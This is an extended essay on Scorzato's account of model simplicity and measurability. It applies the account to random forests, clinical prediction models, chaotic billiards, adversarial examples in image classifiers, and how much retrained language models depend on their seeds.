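Once the table is fixed, each tree is an independent random draw, so its vote on a given patient is like the toss of a biased coin. The share of yes votes therefore varies with the seed by a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, for 500 trees, and at most 0.22 points for 50,000. A hospital that needs the score only to the nearest few points can leave out the seed if it grows enough trees. Scorzato compares forests in this respect with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods that average over many random samples. Scientists often can't prove that such an average has converged, but they have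 good working rules for checking it.

A very large forest is long but hardly depends on its seed. Single trees and networks are less stable. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, each time from new random weights, and got 32 different solutions that were about equally accurate. Regressions can be unstable too if the researcher first selects the features. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions may fit almost equally well while differing in which features appear to matter. So even a short model can depend on small details of the data.

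Because the features are well defined, the hospital can also state that its score applies only to patients between 40 and 80 whose blood pressure lies within a certain range, and its software can exclude everyone else. Nobody can write a comparable rule for the pixels of a photograph. However, the rule is not a complete safeguard. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. This association was true in the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors used the score to decide whom to treat, the association would no longer hold, even though every patient's features might still be within the permitted range.

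*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reaches a similar ranking from a different definition of interpretability. It counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about the predictions of models in that class. Assuming that certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, it proves that linear and tree-based models are more interpretable than neural networks, but it finds no clear order between linear and tree-based models. The result about trees may not apply to a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of trees.

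### Breiman's hepatitis patients

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because he thought working out how 100 trees had reached a vote was a Herculean task. Running one patient through the invented forest by hand would take about seven questions per tree, or some 3,500 in all, if the trees were balanced. Breiman still argued that statisticians should aim for accurate information instead of interpretability, and that a forest could supply that information.

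Breiman's main example was a table of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 features for each patient. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression had an error of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%, a difference of about eight patients in 155. To find out which features mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the patients left out of each tree's training data, and measured how much the forest's error rose. Shuffling features 12 and 17 raised it most. The regression's coefficients had pointed to features 7 and 11 instead, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

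Features 12 and 17 were highly correlated, so either could replace the other. The statisticians Diaconis and Efron had earlier resampled the same data 500 times and repeated the feature selection each time. None of the four features in the original analysis, including number 12, was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and they concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman pointed out that the correlation explains this result, because a model that already contains one of two interchangeable features gains little from the other, so each is often left out.

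Breiman then tried a regression on feature 12 alone, and its error was 15.7%. This model has two coefficients and is more accurate than the full regression, which has twenty, so the full regression is obsolete by Scorzato's rule. The forest is not obsolete, because it is still more accurate than the smaller regression. The 15.7% is probably a little too low, since Breiman chose the feature using the same patients, but the result supports Scorzato's advice to use complex models to find features for simple ones.

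### Recent comparisons on clinical tables

Breiman thought that simple models usually lose accuracy on medical data, and many people still assume a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof of it. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful features. For example, she says that three rules based on age and number of past crimes predict whether a defendant will be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use for this purpose.

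Clinical studies mostly support her. Many report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports almost identical results for logistic regression, a random forest and two related methods. It also cites a review of 71 earlier comparisons, in which machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in the studies at low risk of bias. A likely reason is that the risk of high blood pressure rises fairly steadily with age and weight, which leaves little else for a more flexible model to fit.

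*Information rather than architecture*, a 2026 study of women at risk of cervical precancer, compared ten kinds of model under one protocol, and none improved on logistic regression. Leaving out the clinician's own assessment lowered the regression's AUC from 0.757 to 0.689, so the choice of information mattered much more than the choice of model. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, a 2025 meta-analysis on complications after heart attacks, complex models did very well on training data but worse than regression on validation data (0.76 against 0.80 on a measure similar to the AUC). These pooled figures are weaker evidence, because the models may have been tested on different patients.

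There are exceptions. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* compared models on the same ten features and obtained an AUC of 0.728 for regression, 0.787 for a forest and 0.822 for TabPFN, a neural network already trained for use on tables. The sample was small, and the results varied by 0.05 to 0.10 from one part of the data to another. *Development and validation of gallstone disease risk factor identification model* reports an AUC of 0.747 for a forest and 0.694 for regression. It also reports that the forest correctly classified 86% of the patients with gallstones and 91% of those without. On the same patients, those rates would require an AUC of at least 0.86 × 0.91, or 0.78, so the forest's figures cannot all come from one test.

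A good AUC also does not guarantee good probabilities. If a model gives a group of patients a risk of 20%, about 20% of them should turn out to have the condition. In *TabBioMed* (2026), a large comparison on biomedical tables, a version of TabPFN had the best average rank by AUC, 6.3, but an average rank of only 12 for how closely its probabilities matched observed rates. Under Scorzato's rule, these are separate kinds of accuracy, so a complex model that ranks patients better but gives worse probabilities does not displace a regression.

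If a regression and a forest are equally accurate in every respect, the rule favours the regression. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* found no statistical difference between a penalised regression and a forest, and noted that a clinician can see why the regression flagged a patient from its table of odds ratios. The researchers still kept the forest as their main model because they had planned to explain its predictions with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

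## Rewriting a complex model as a simple one: a billiard and an image classifier

The hospital's regression has a shorter statement than its forest, but that depends on the language used. If one symbol stood for all 500 trees, the whole forest could be stated in a single character. Scorzato's measure takes the shortest statement of a model in any language, so unless something excludes such symbols, every model is equally simple and the comparisons so far are meaningless. He excludes them with a condition on measurement. Scorzato (2012) defended this condition in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science* with the example of a billiard table, and in 2024 he extended the defence to neural networks.

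### A theory in one symbol

The trick of packing a theory into one equation, Ξ = 0, takes very little work. Newton's second law says that F − ma = 0, and Ohm's law for electric circuits says that V − IR = 0. Now let

Ξ = (F − ma)² + (V − IR)².

Squares are never negative, so Ξ is zero only if both brackets are zero, and the equation Ξ = 0 is equivalent to both laws together. We can add a square to Ξ for every other law of physics, and the equation Ξ = 0 stays just as short.

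In 2016, Scorzato applied this rewriting to the Standard Model and Einstein's theory of gravity together. The rewritten theory no longer shows the thirty or so free parameters or the lack of an elegant link to gravity, and it fits the data exactly as well as before. If a short statement were all that mattered, physicists would have no reason to look for a better fundamental theory.

Scorzato attributes the general objection, that some language makes any set of axioms trivially short, to the philosopher Kevin Kelly and to Votsis, in *Philosophy of Science and Information*. This objection affects Scorzato because it would leave him with nothing to measure. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, also asked how a fixed preference for simple theories could help anyone find a truth that may be complex, and judged the textbook answers wishful, circular or irrelevant.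 That doubt does not affect Scorzato, who does not claim that simple theories are more likely to be true.

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Scorzato treats Ξ = 0 as a general version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman coined the word "grue" for a stone that is either green and first seen before a certain date, t₀, or blue and first seen after t₀. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Before t₀, every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two laws give different predictions for emeralds first seen after t₀.

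Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. "Grue" looks complicated to us because we need a date to define it, but a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need one to define "green", as "grue if first seen before t₀, and bleen if first seen after". Logic gives no reason to prefer our vocabulary to hers, just as it gives no reason to prefer the usual equations of physics to Ξ = 0.

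### Measurements without gaps

Scorzato answers that nobody can measure Ξ directly. He thinks saying so is not enough, because translating Ξ into ordinary terms is no more complicated than building the Large Hadron Collider and interpreting its collisions. A supporter of Ξ could also secretly measure the ordinary quantities, calculate Ξ from them and announce the result.

His reason is that a single direct measurement gives one central value and one unbroken range around it. A thermometer might show a temperature between 30.1 and 30.2 °C. If yesterday's record said that one measurement had found "either 29.31 ± 0.01 °C or 32.05 ± 0.01 °C", we would conclude that something had gone wrong and measure again. If the supporter of Ξ measures an ordinary quantity within some margin and translates that margin into values of Ξ, he will in general get several ranges with gaps between them. He can cover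 the gaps with one wide range, but he loses precision. In both cases the version with Ξ fails Scorzato's test for equivalent formulations.

His 2025 paper makes this a postulate. The result of a single direct measurement, in any number of dimensions, is a central value inside a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. On a line, the convex sets are the unbroken intervals. In a plane, a rectangle is convex but a crescent isn't, even though it is in one piece, so the postulate is somewhat stricter than the 2012 condition. In Scorzato's version for probabilities, where P(Q) is the probability that one measurement gives the value Q, the values with P(Q) ≥ l must form a convex set for every level l. For a single quantity, this means P has only one peak.

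The idea of convexity comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in 1990 that natural properties form convex regions in a space of qualities. Scorzato requires convexity only of quantities that count as directly measurable in a model, and only within the small region of a measurement's uncertainty. He does not want to ban quantities that nobody can measure at all, such as the wave function of a quark, because good theories contain them too.

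When the possible results are separate items, such as digits, one must first define which are close together. The digit 7 is next to 6 and 8 on an electronic display, but it may be closer to 1 in a handwritten record. Scorzato says the distances should reflect how likely people or instruments are to confuse one result with another.

In 2012, he conceded that grue was perfectly measurable and that his measure of simplicity gave no reason to prefer either of the two laws about emeralds. He now holds that grue is measurable only indirectly. Suppose somebody finds a green emerald so close to t₀ that her clock cannot show whether it was before or after. Her result is one small region in the language of green and blue, green at about t₀, but two separate regions in the language of grue and bleen, grue just before t₀ and bleen just after.

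However, if an instrument responded directly to grue, its unbroken range around t₀ would likewise split when translated into green and blue. The postulate therefore does not distinguish the two languages without a further fact about instruments. A colorimeter is enough to detect green, but detecting grue also requires a way to tell the date. Scorzato appeals to this fact as well, and the argument depends mostly on it.

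Long after t₀, there is a more practical difficulty. Nobody can sort a bag of green emeralds into grue and bleen unless someone recorded when people first saw each stone. Scorzato uses the same point against conspiracy theories, taking as his example the satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its believers need the special assumption that everyone who claims to have lived in Bielefeld is lying. They can hide this assumption by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there, and then saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. That sentence is as short as "people rarely lie". But if "Ξ-people" is to replace "people" throughout science, surveys on every subject will have to include a question about whether the respondent has lived in Bielefeld, which existing surveys lack. No law of nature forbids such surveys, so this obstacle is weaker than the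 one he found in the billiard.

### A ball on a mushroom-shaped table

*What Do Bouncing Balls Tell us About Order and Chaos?* (2026) explains that a ball follows regular, repeating paths on billiard tables of some shapes, while on others its motion quickly becomes disordered. Scorzato's table is shaped like a mushroom, with a rectangular stem and a curved cap. The ball is practically a point, does not spin, and loses no energy to friction or the walls. An observer can measure its position to within a millimetre and the time to within a tenth of a second.

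Four numbers describe the ball at any moment, two for its position q and two for its momentum p. Its motion follows from the formula for its energy,

H = p²/2m + V(q),

where m is its mass and V is zero on the table and infinite outside. Scorzato counts about 35 characters for this formula and its definitions, and a few more for the shape of the table.

A much shorter theory gives every state of the ball a new label, ξ, which consists of the position and momentum that the ball had at the starting time t₀. These starting values don't change as the ball moves, so the law of motion is "ξ = constant", and the formula for the energy is no longer needed.

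Users of the new theory still have to connect it to what they observe. If they keep measuring positions, they need to know how to get from ξ to the ball's position at a later time. Because they have discarded the energy formula, they must write out this translation itself, which gets longer with every bounce.

Otherwise they must claim to measure ξ directly. This is easy at t₀, when ξ and the ordinary description agree. But after a few bounces, balls that started next to each other have separated, and balls that started far apart have arrived at nearly the same place. A measurement of the ball's position to within a millimetre then corresponds to many tiny, separate ranges of starting positions. The corners of the table make this worse by splitting up neighbouring paths. Scorzato's users could define a new ξ for each time they want to measure, but they would soon need almost as many basic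 quantities as they had data.

In a simpler system, we take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole part, and repeat. This rule is written x → 2x mod 1. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that has crossed the binary point. After nine steps, the first digit after the point is therefore the one that was originally tenth.

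The tenth binary digit of a number changes each time the number increases by 1/1024, which is a little less than 0.001. If we measure the starting value to within ±0.001, the range of possible values is 0.002 wide and includes both numbers with a 0 in that place and numbers with a 1, so we can't tell whether x will be above or below one half after nine steps.

Now let ξ be the starting value, and suppose that we measure x after ten steps instead, again to within ±0.001. The starting value could have been (x + k)/1024 for any whole number k from 0 to 1,023. Each k gives a range about two millionths wide, and neighbouring ranges are about a thousandth apart. A correct report of ξ would have to list 1,024 separate ranges. A single range that covered them all would extend from almost 0 to almost 1 and would tell us practically nothing. (On the billiard table, exact knowledge of the ball's present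 state would reveal where it started, whereas the doubling rule destroys that information. With limited precision, the effect is much the same.)

A supporter of ξ might reply that she can keep a record. Since ξ never changes, a value measured at t₀ to within a millimetre is still correct to within a millimetre an hour later, and its range has no gaps. But she cannot learn from the record where the ball is now, whereas in the ordinary theory anyone can walk up to the table and find out. Scorzato's argument requires only that the two formulations make different things measurable.

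His argument shows that the most natural way of trivialising this theory fails but, as he acknowledges, not that every way does. The argument also works only for a theory with rich consequences. Even the idealised solar system is too simple, because its orbits repeat regularly. He thinks a few well-chosen basic quantities might also make Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the planets circling the Earth, very concise.

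He replies that most real models draw on physics, that physics is full of chaotic systems, and that one chaotic part of a theory restricts the language for the whole theory. The last step seems too strong. A person can keep the ordinary words for billiard balls and add one special word for emeralds, and we would then have to ask whether that word is measurable. He also concludes, more modestly and safely, that nobody may assume a theory has a trivially short formulation until someone has found one.

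### A classifier with one parameter

Neural networks use hardly any physics, so the billiard example does not rule out using the same trick to rewrite a complex network as a simple one. Scorzato's 2024 paper therefore gives a separate argument about a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs.

The network passes a photograph's pixels through many layers, and the last layer outputs a number, ξ₀, between 0 (certainly a cat) and 1 (certainly a dog). If we describe each photograph by its ξ₀ instead of its pixels, the whole model reduces to one rule, which gives "cat" if ξ₀ is below 1/2 and "dog" otherwise. The rule's only parameter is the threshold of 1/2, even if computing ξ₀ took a billion weights.

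The number ξ₀ indicates whether the network will classify the photograph as a cat, not whether the photograph actually shows one. Scorzato calls photographs that the network classifies as cats or dogs "p-cats" and "p-dogs", with "p" for "predicted". He asks whether being a p-cat can be measured. Measuring a picture means recording the colour of each pixel with limited precision, and he takes the sensitivity of the human eye as the limit. In his view, being a p-cat is measurable only if no imperceptible change can turn an almost certain p-cat into an almost certain p-dog.

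Adversarial examples result from changes of this kind. Scorzato cites the computer scientist Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2014 described images that a network misclassifies even though people cannot tell them apart from images it classifies correctly. The network's confidence in the wrong answer is often above 99%.

A logistic regression on pixels is enough to show how this can happen. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each is a multiple of 1/255 between 0 and 1, and that every coefficient is either 0.01 or −0.01. For one photograph of a cat, z is −3, so the probability of "dog" is 5%. If we raise every number that has a positive coefficient by 1/255 and lower all the others by the same amount, each change adds only 0.01/255 to z, but together they add 5.9. The probability of "dog" rises to 95%, although nobody could see the difference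 in the photograph. If we instead choose at random whether to raise or lower each number, the changes almost cancel, and z typically moves by about 0.015.

Scorzato concludes that the one-parameter formulation is not measurable and so is not a legitimate version of the network. He says he has not proved that every network lacks a short, measurable formulation. Until someone finds one, he takes the standard formulation, with all its weights, as the best estimate of a network's complexity.

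He nevertheless believes that this refutes Kelly and Votsis once measurability is required, which claims too much. Refuting the claim that there is always some way to make a model trivially short would require ruling out every way, and he has ruled out only one. He has shown that their argument has a gap, as he himself put it in 2012. The gap still matters because, without the measurability requirement, their argument would automatically apply to every model.

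### How much adversarial examples can prove

In *Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a reviewer at HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, praises Scorzato's grasp of recent technical results but warns that critics may find his definition of "measurable" close to circular. Scorzato assumes that a measurable quantity cannot take different values, with high confidence, for imperceptibly different data. This is practically the negation of the definition of an adversarial example. The reviewer asks why we should exclude something from measurement merely because we cannot perceive the difference.

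In Scorzato's defence, he had already argued in 2012, using thermometers rather than networks as his example, that a measurement must give an unbroken range. But adversarial examples don't violate this older condition. The output of an ordinary network varies continuously with the pixel values, so if we gradually change a p-cat into a p-dog, ξ₀ passes through every value in between. If we know the pixels only as precisely as the eye can see them, the possible values of ξ₀ may extend from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but they have no gaps.

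That range is too wide. Scorzato could say, without circularity, that a quantity is not measurable if measuring it may rule nothing out. The argument would then depend on how precisely we can measure ξ₀, and there are two reasons to think we can measure it more precisely than he assumes.

One is that most measurement errors are random. In the regression above, random errors of one step hardly affect z, so its expected distribution has a single narrow peak, and ξ₀ satisfies the probability version of the 2025 postulate. Pushing all the errors in the same direction takes an adversary who knows the coefficients. Deep networks, too, usually tolerate random noise much better than changes chosen to mislead them. On the billiard table, by contrast, almost any small error grows with each bounce. This difference matters for measurement, despite the strong analogies Scorzato sees between adversarial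 examples and chaos.

Elsewhere in his paper, he rejects the idea that adversarial examples are too rare among natural images to matter. He argues that nobody can say how rare they are because nobody can characterise the space of possible natural images, and researchers have found adversarial examples among natural images too. That is a good answer to the question of how far to trust a network's confidence scores. But to measure ξ₀ for one photograph, we only need to know our camera's errors around that photograph, which engineers can determine.

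The other reason is that the human eye does not have to set the limit. Scientists routinely measure things that nobody can see, and Scorzato himself remarked in 2016 that the eye is already an instrument. A digital file, for example, records differences of one step in 255 even if nobody notices them.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these invisible differences can carry real information. They altered photographs imperceptibly until a network assigned each one to a different class, then labelled each with that class, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures, nearly all of which looked mislabelled, and it did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

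The new network could not have learned this from the visible animals, since they contradicted the labels. It must have learned from faint patterns that the alterations had introduced, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, ξ₀ jumps between pictures that look the same partly because the pictures differ in something that helps to predict the label. ξ₀ would then be less like grue and more like a quantity that we need a better instrument than the eye to measure. The network would still be no easier to interpret, because nobody has a short description of the patterns.

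The HLRS reviewer instead attributes adversarial examples to a mathematical phenomenon called concentration of measure. If we toss a coin 10,000 times, about half of all possible sequences contain at least 5,000 heads, but about 98% either do or would if we changed at most 100 tosses (1%). With so many tosses, nearly every sequence is close to the dividing line. A photograph has even more pixel values than this, and if photographs were spread out in the same way, any line between two large classes would run very close to most of them. The reviewer infers that adversarial examples will always exist, however we specify the model.

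This inference depends on how photographs are distributed. Real photographs occupy a tiny, highly structured part of all possible pixel arrangements, and photographs of cats may be further from photographs of dogs than the coin example suggests. People also classify photographs the same way when the pixels change imperceptibly. So concentration of measure may explain why adversarial examples are hard to avoid without showing that every classifier must have them. If the reviewer is right, however, Scorzato's argument applies to every image classifier of this kind, including very simple ones such as the regression on pixels.

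### Networks that resist small changes

Engineers can make a network more robust through adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that misleads the network most, and the network then trains on the altered image with the correct label. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and allows an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

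Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reported a network that classified 74% of the images correctly under such attacks, the best result at the time. The best networks classified nearly all unaltered images correctly. Bartoldson's team predicted that larger networks and more data would raise the 74% only slowly, to a limit of about 90%. They estimated that people would not do much better than 90% on the attacked images either, because some attacks change a small picture so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. Some of the remaining failures are therefore not adversarial examples in Scorzato's sense, since the change is visible, but many are, given the gap of 16 points between 74% and 90%.

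Suppose engineers closed this gap and built a network that no imperceptible change could mislead. By the test Scorzato applied to p-cats, ξ₀ would be measurable and the one-parameter formulation would be legitimate. The network's complexity would fall from a billion characters to a few dozen, yet it would still have all its weights, and people would understand it no better. If adversarial examples were the only obstacle to a trivial formulation, robustness would make any network interpretable in Scorzato's sense, which is hard to believe.

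But he also requires a model's assumptions to include a description of its measuring devices, and the only device that measures ξ₀ is the network. The weights therefore stay in the count, whether the network is robust or fragile.

But he may not be able to apply this requirement consistently. In his 2016 discussion of electromagnetism, he says we can define the theory without explaining how an electric field meter works. We only need to assume that such meters exist and that their displays correspond to the field. Someone could say the same about a camera with a network inside it, and call it a p-cat meter.

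The best answer, which Scorzato does not give, is that physicists can measure an electric field in several independent ways and check one meter against another. If a meter breaks, they can build a different one from the laws that connect the field to charges and forces. But if the weights of the network in a p-cat meter are lost, no other instrument or known law determines ξ₀ for a new photograph, so the description of the meter has to include the weights.

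The exception would be a network that agreed with people about every picture, including strange ones absent from its training data. The human eye would then be a second instrument for measuring ξ₀, and being a p-cat would be as measurable as being a tree, which Scorzato accepts as an observation with the values true and false. We could predict all the network's answers from one sentence, that it calls a cat whatever people call a cat. But the difficult part, recognising cats, would be left to human vision, which nobody can describe in a few lines either.

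## Language models retrained from different seeds, and how much must be written down

Scorzato would stop counting all of a neural network's weights if a few simple training rules determined its predictions. Researchers can test whether the rules do so by retraining the network with a new seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, and seeing what changes. He points out that such tests take a lot of computing, but several groups have run them.

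### Fifty training runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained part of Pythia, a family of open language models. They chose five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and added nine new runs to the one that already existed for each size, which makes fifty in all. Every run used the same code, settings and data, about 300 billion tokens of English text (a token is a word or part of a word). The seed set the initial weights. It also shuffled the documents before the program cut them into training sequences, so no two runs saw quite the same sequences. Because both things changed together, the runs can't show which of them caused a difference.

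Average scores on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, except in two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, where the training error suddenly jumped and the scores dropped.

Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between two models by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions to which both give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Between models trained from different seeds, κ ended up at about 0.5. If c is 25%, as on a test with four options, this means that the two models give the same answer to five questions in eight. Two models with practically the same score therefore disagree on the other three.

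These models are small, and on four of the eight tests they did no better than guessing. A better model would agree more with its retrained copies because more of their answers would be right. So 0.5 probably overstates how much the seed matters in the far larger models now in use, but nobody can tell from these runs by how much.

The models' internal workings looked more alike. For each run, van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from the model's internal activity, such as a word's part of speech or whether it names a person. The classifiers did about equally well for every seed and improved at the same stages of training. The researchers conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds, but their measurements support the narrower claim that the same information is present to about the same degree. They also measured how far the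 representations moved between successive stages of a single run, but not how far they differed between runs.

They cite earlier work which found that certain small mechanisms appear in Pythia models of every size after 2 to 10 billion tokens, including the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Separately trained networks may therefore contain many of the same parts, though not necessarily in the same places. Rearranging the units in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change the output. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,567 possible orders, so two networks can have very different lists of weights and still give identical answers. This doesn't affect Scorzato's measure, because a rearranged network is another formulation of the same model. He has to count the seed only because networks trained from different seeds give different answers.

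### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

The classic evidence on such differences comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, fifty times on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

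They then tested the fifty networks on altered copies of the test photographs. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The drop alone is little evidence about the effect of seeds, because the training rules would explain a weakness common to all fifty networks, but they don't explain the spread. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor guide to accuracy on the altered ones, so no one could have chosen the best network for pixelated images in advance.

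D'Amour and colleagues found the same in medicine. They trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the initial weights for the last stage of training. The classifiers' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave probabilities that were almost equally trustworthy for the four familiar types of camera, but clearly differed in trustworthiness for the fifth.

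For language, they trained BERT from five seeds, then trained each of the five models further from twenty seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. The hundred resulting models were about equally good at this. But when the models compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with one about a man or a woman, the correlation between their ratings and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

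Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences in gender bias between seeds, but they suspect that their bias tests were unreliable. That explanation fits the BERT results less well, because models that shared one of the five first-stage networks tended to resemble each other, and random test error would not produce this pattern. The differences may still concern the particular test sentences more than bias in general.

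These experiments support Scorzato's claim that the architecture and the training domain are not enough to determine what a network will predict. But one can leave out the seed if one only wants the accuracy on photographs from the same source, because anyone who trains a ResNet-50 in this way can expect that accuracy to be within a few tenths of a percentage point of 75.9%, whatever the seed. The seed becomes an assumption when one wants to know the network's answer for a particular photograph, or its accuracy on a new kind of photograph.

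### Convergence rules

Scorzato contrasts networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, where he accepts accurate working rules in place of a proof that a simulation has settled down. One widely used rule comes from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin. The scientist starts several simulations at very different points, draws n samples from each and computes

R = √( (n − 1)/n + V/W ).

W is the variance of the samples within each simulation, averaged over the simulations, and V is the variance of the simulations' averages. If the simulations have all settled into the same distribution, their averages nearly coincide and R is close to 1. If the averages differ as much as the samples within a single simulation, V equals W and R is about 1.4. Practitioners usually require R to be below 1.1, or below a stricter limit such as 1.01.

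D'Amour and colleagues made a comparable check, testing whether the accuracies of the fifty networks differed by more than they would if the errors had fallen on the networks at random. They found no clear sign of this on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.20), but they did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), which shows some of the same kinds of object in different settings and arrangements. Read as a convergence test, this means that the fifty runs agree well enough for classifying ImageNet photographs but not ObjectNet ones.

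But the analogy no longer holds when the test fails. Every simulation of a Markov chain would reach the same target distribution if it ran for long enough, so the remedy is to keep running it. Networks trained from different seeds have no such shared target. In PolyPythias, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 after roughly 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps and stayed there, while each model's answers kept getting closer to its own final ones.

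Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for a rule to identify failed runs. They summarised the weights at each stage of training with a few statistics and used these to sort the stages into five states. Nearly every run passed through the states in order, while the two failed runs fell back into earlier ones. The method predicted the final scores of the largest models well, but only from the record of at least 120,000 steps, more than four fifths of training. That result rests on ten runs, two of which account for most of the differences in score. As a rule for deciding whether training has gone well, the method falls far short of those available to users of Markov chains.

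Averaging can also remove the need to specify a seed. The hospital could leave out its forest's seed if it grew enough trees, and engineers likewise average the predictions of several networks trained from different seeds. The average over a thousand networks would hardly depend on any single seed, so Scorzato could drop the seeds from the list of assumptions. The instruction to train and average a thousand networks is barely longer than the instruction to train one. The average would still depend on whatever the runs had in common, such as the range from which the program draws the initial weights.

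### The length of one language model

A seed is only a few digits long, so dependence on the seed makes a model's description long only if listing the weights is the shortest way to record the seed's effect. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters is a good test case because its weights, training code and data are public.

A common format uses two bytes per weight, so the list of weights takes 820 million bytes. A byte can hold one character, which makes the list more than a million times as long as the Newtonian model of the solar system.

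Rounding the weights shortens the list. If each weight can take only sixteen values, it needs half a byte, and the list shrinks to 205 million bytes. But rounding changes some of the model's answers, and by Scorzato's definition the rounded network is an equivalent formulation only if those changes are smaller than the precision claimed for the model. Savings that leave the answers unchanged are harder to find. For example, being able to reorder the units of a layer saves about a thousand bytes in a layer with two million bytes of weights.

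Most files can't be shortened at all, and fewer than one in a million can be compressed by even 20 bits. But a trained network is not a random file, because its training program, data and seed describe it completely, as they do for the hospital's forest.

For Pythia, this description is much longer than the weights. The code is negligible, but the training text is 300 billion tokens, or 600 billion bytes at two bytes per token. Replacing the text with the dataset's name, "the Pile", helps only a reader who already has the file. Replacing the weights with "Pythia-410M" has the same problem, and both are versions of the trick with Ξ.

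The network can compress the data while it learns, using a method called prequential coding. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's prediction to encode the next token, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the network gave that token probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Both then train their networks on the token, which keeps the networks identical, and repeat the process for the next token. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

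Suppose that Pythia's tokens take an average of 4 bits each to encode. The data then take 150 billion bytes, still over 180 times as much as the list of weights. Finzi and colleagues therefore subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data using the finished network. The remainder estimates how much information the network has absorbed. On a graph of the training error, it is the area between the curve and its final level. If encoding took an average of only 0.1 bits per token more during training than with the finished network, this area would be 30 billion bits, or 3.75 billion bytes, more than four times the size of the file of weights. Finzi and colleagues recommend the method because a list of weights can greatly overstate the information in a large network trained on little data. Pythia is a small network trained on a great deal of data, and in this example the list of weights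 is shorter than the estimate.

They also describe a stricter method, requential coding, which leaves the data out of the description's length. A second network, the student, trains on tokens that a teacher network generates, and the description records only how the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. If the teacher gives two possible tokens a probability of 1/2 each and the student gives them 1/4 and 3/4, the difference is about 0.2 bits, whereas encoding the token itself with the teacher's probabilities would take 1 bit. In their comparisons, prequential coding typically gave estimates several times larger. But requential coding describes the student, which may behave differently from the original network on other inputs even if it is equally accurate, as the experiments with retrained networks show. For Scorzato, the student is therefore a different model.

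For language models, the list of weights is normally the shortest exact description available. If each weight and each token takes two bytes, the list is shorter than the training data whenever the network has fewer weights than training tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 410 million weights would make the best use of computing power with 8.2 billion training tokens, or twenty per weight. Even at 4 bits each, those tokens would take five times as much space as the two-byte weights. For the hospital's forest, by contrast, the table of patients was shorter than the list of splits and leaves.

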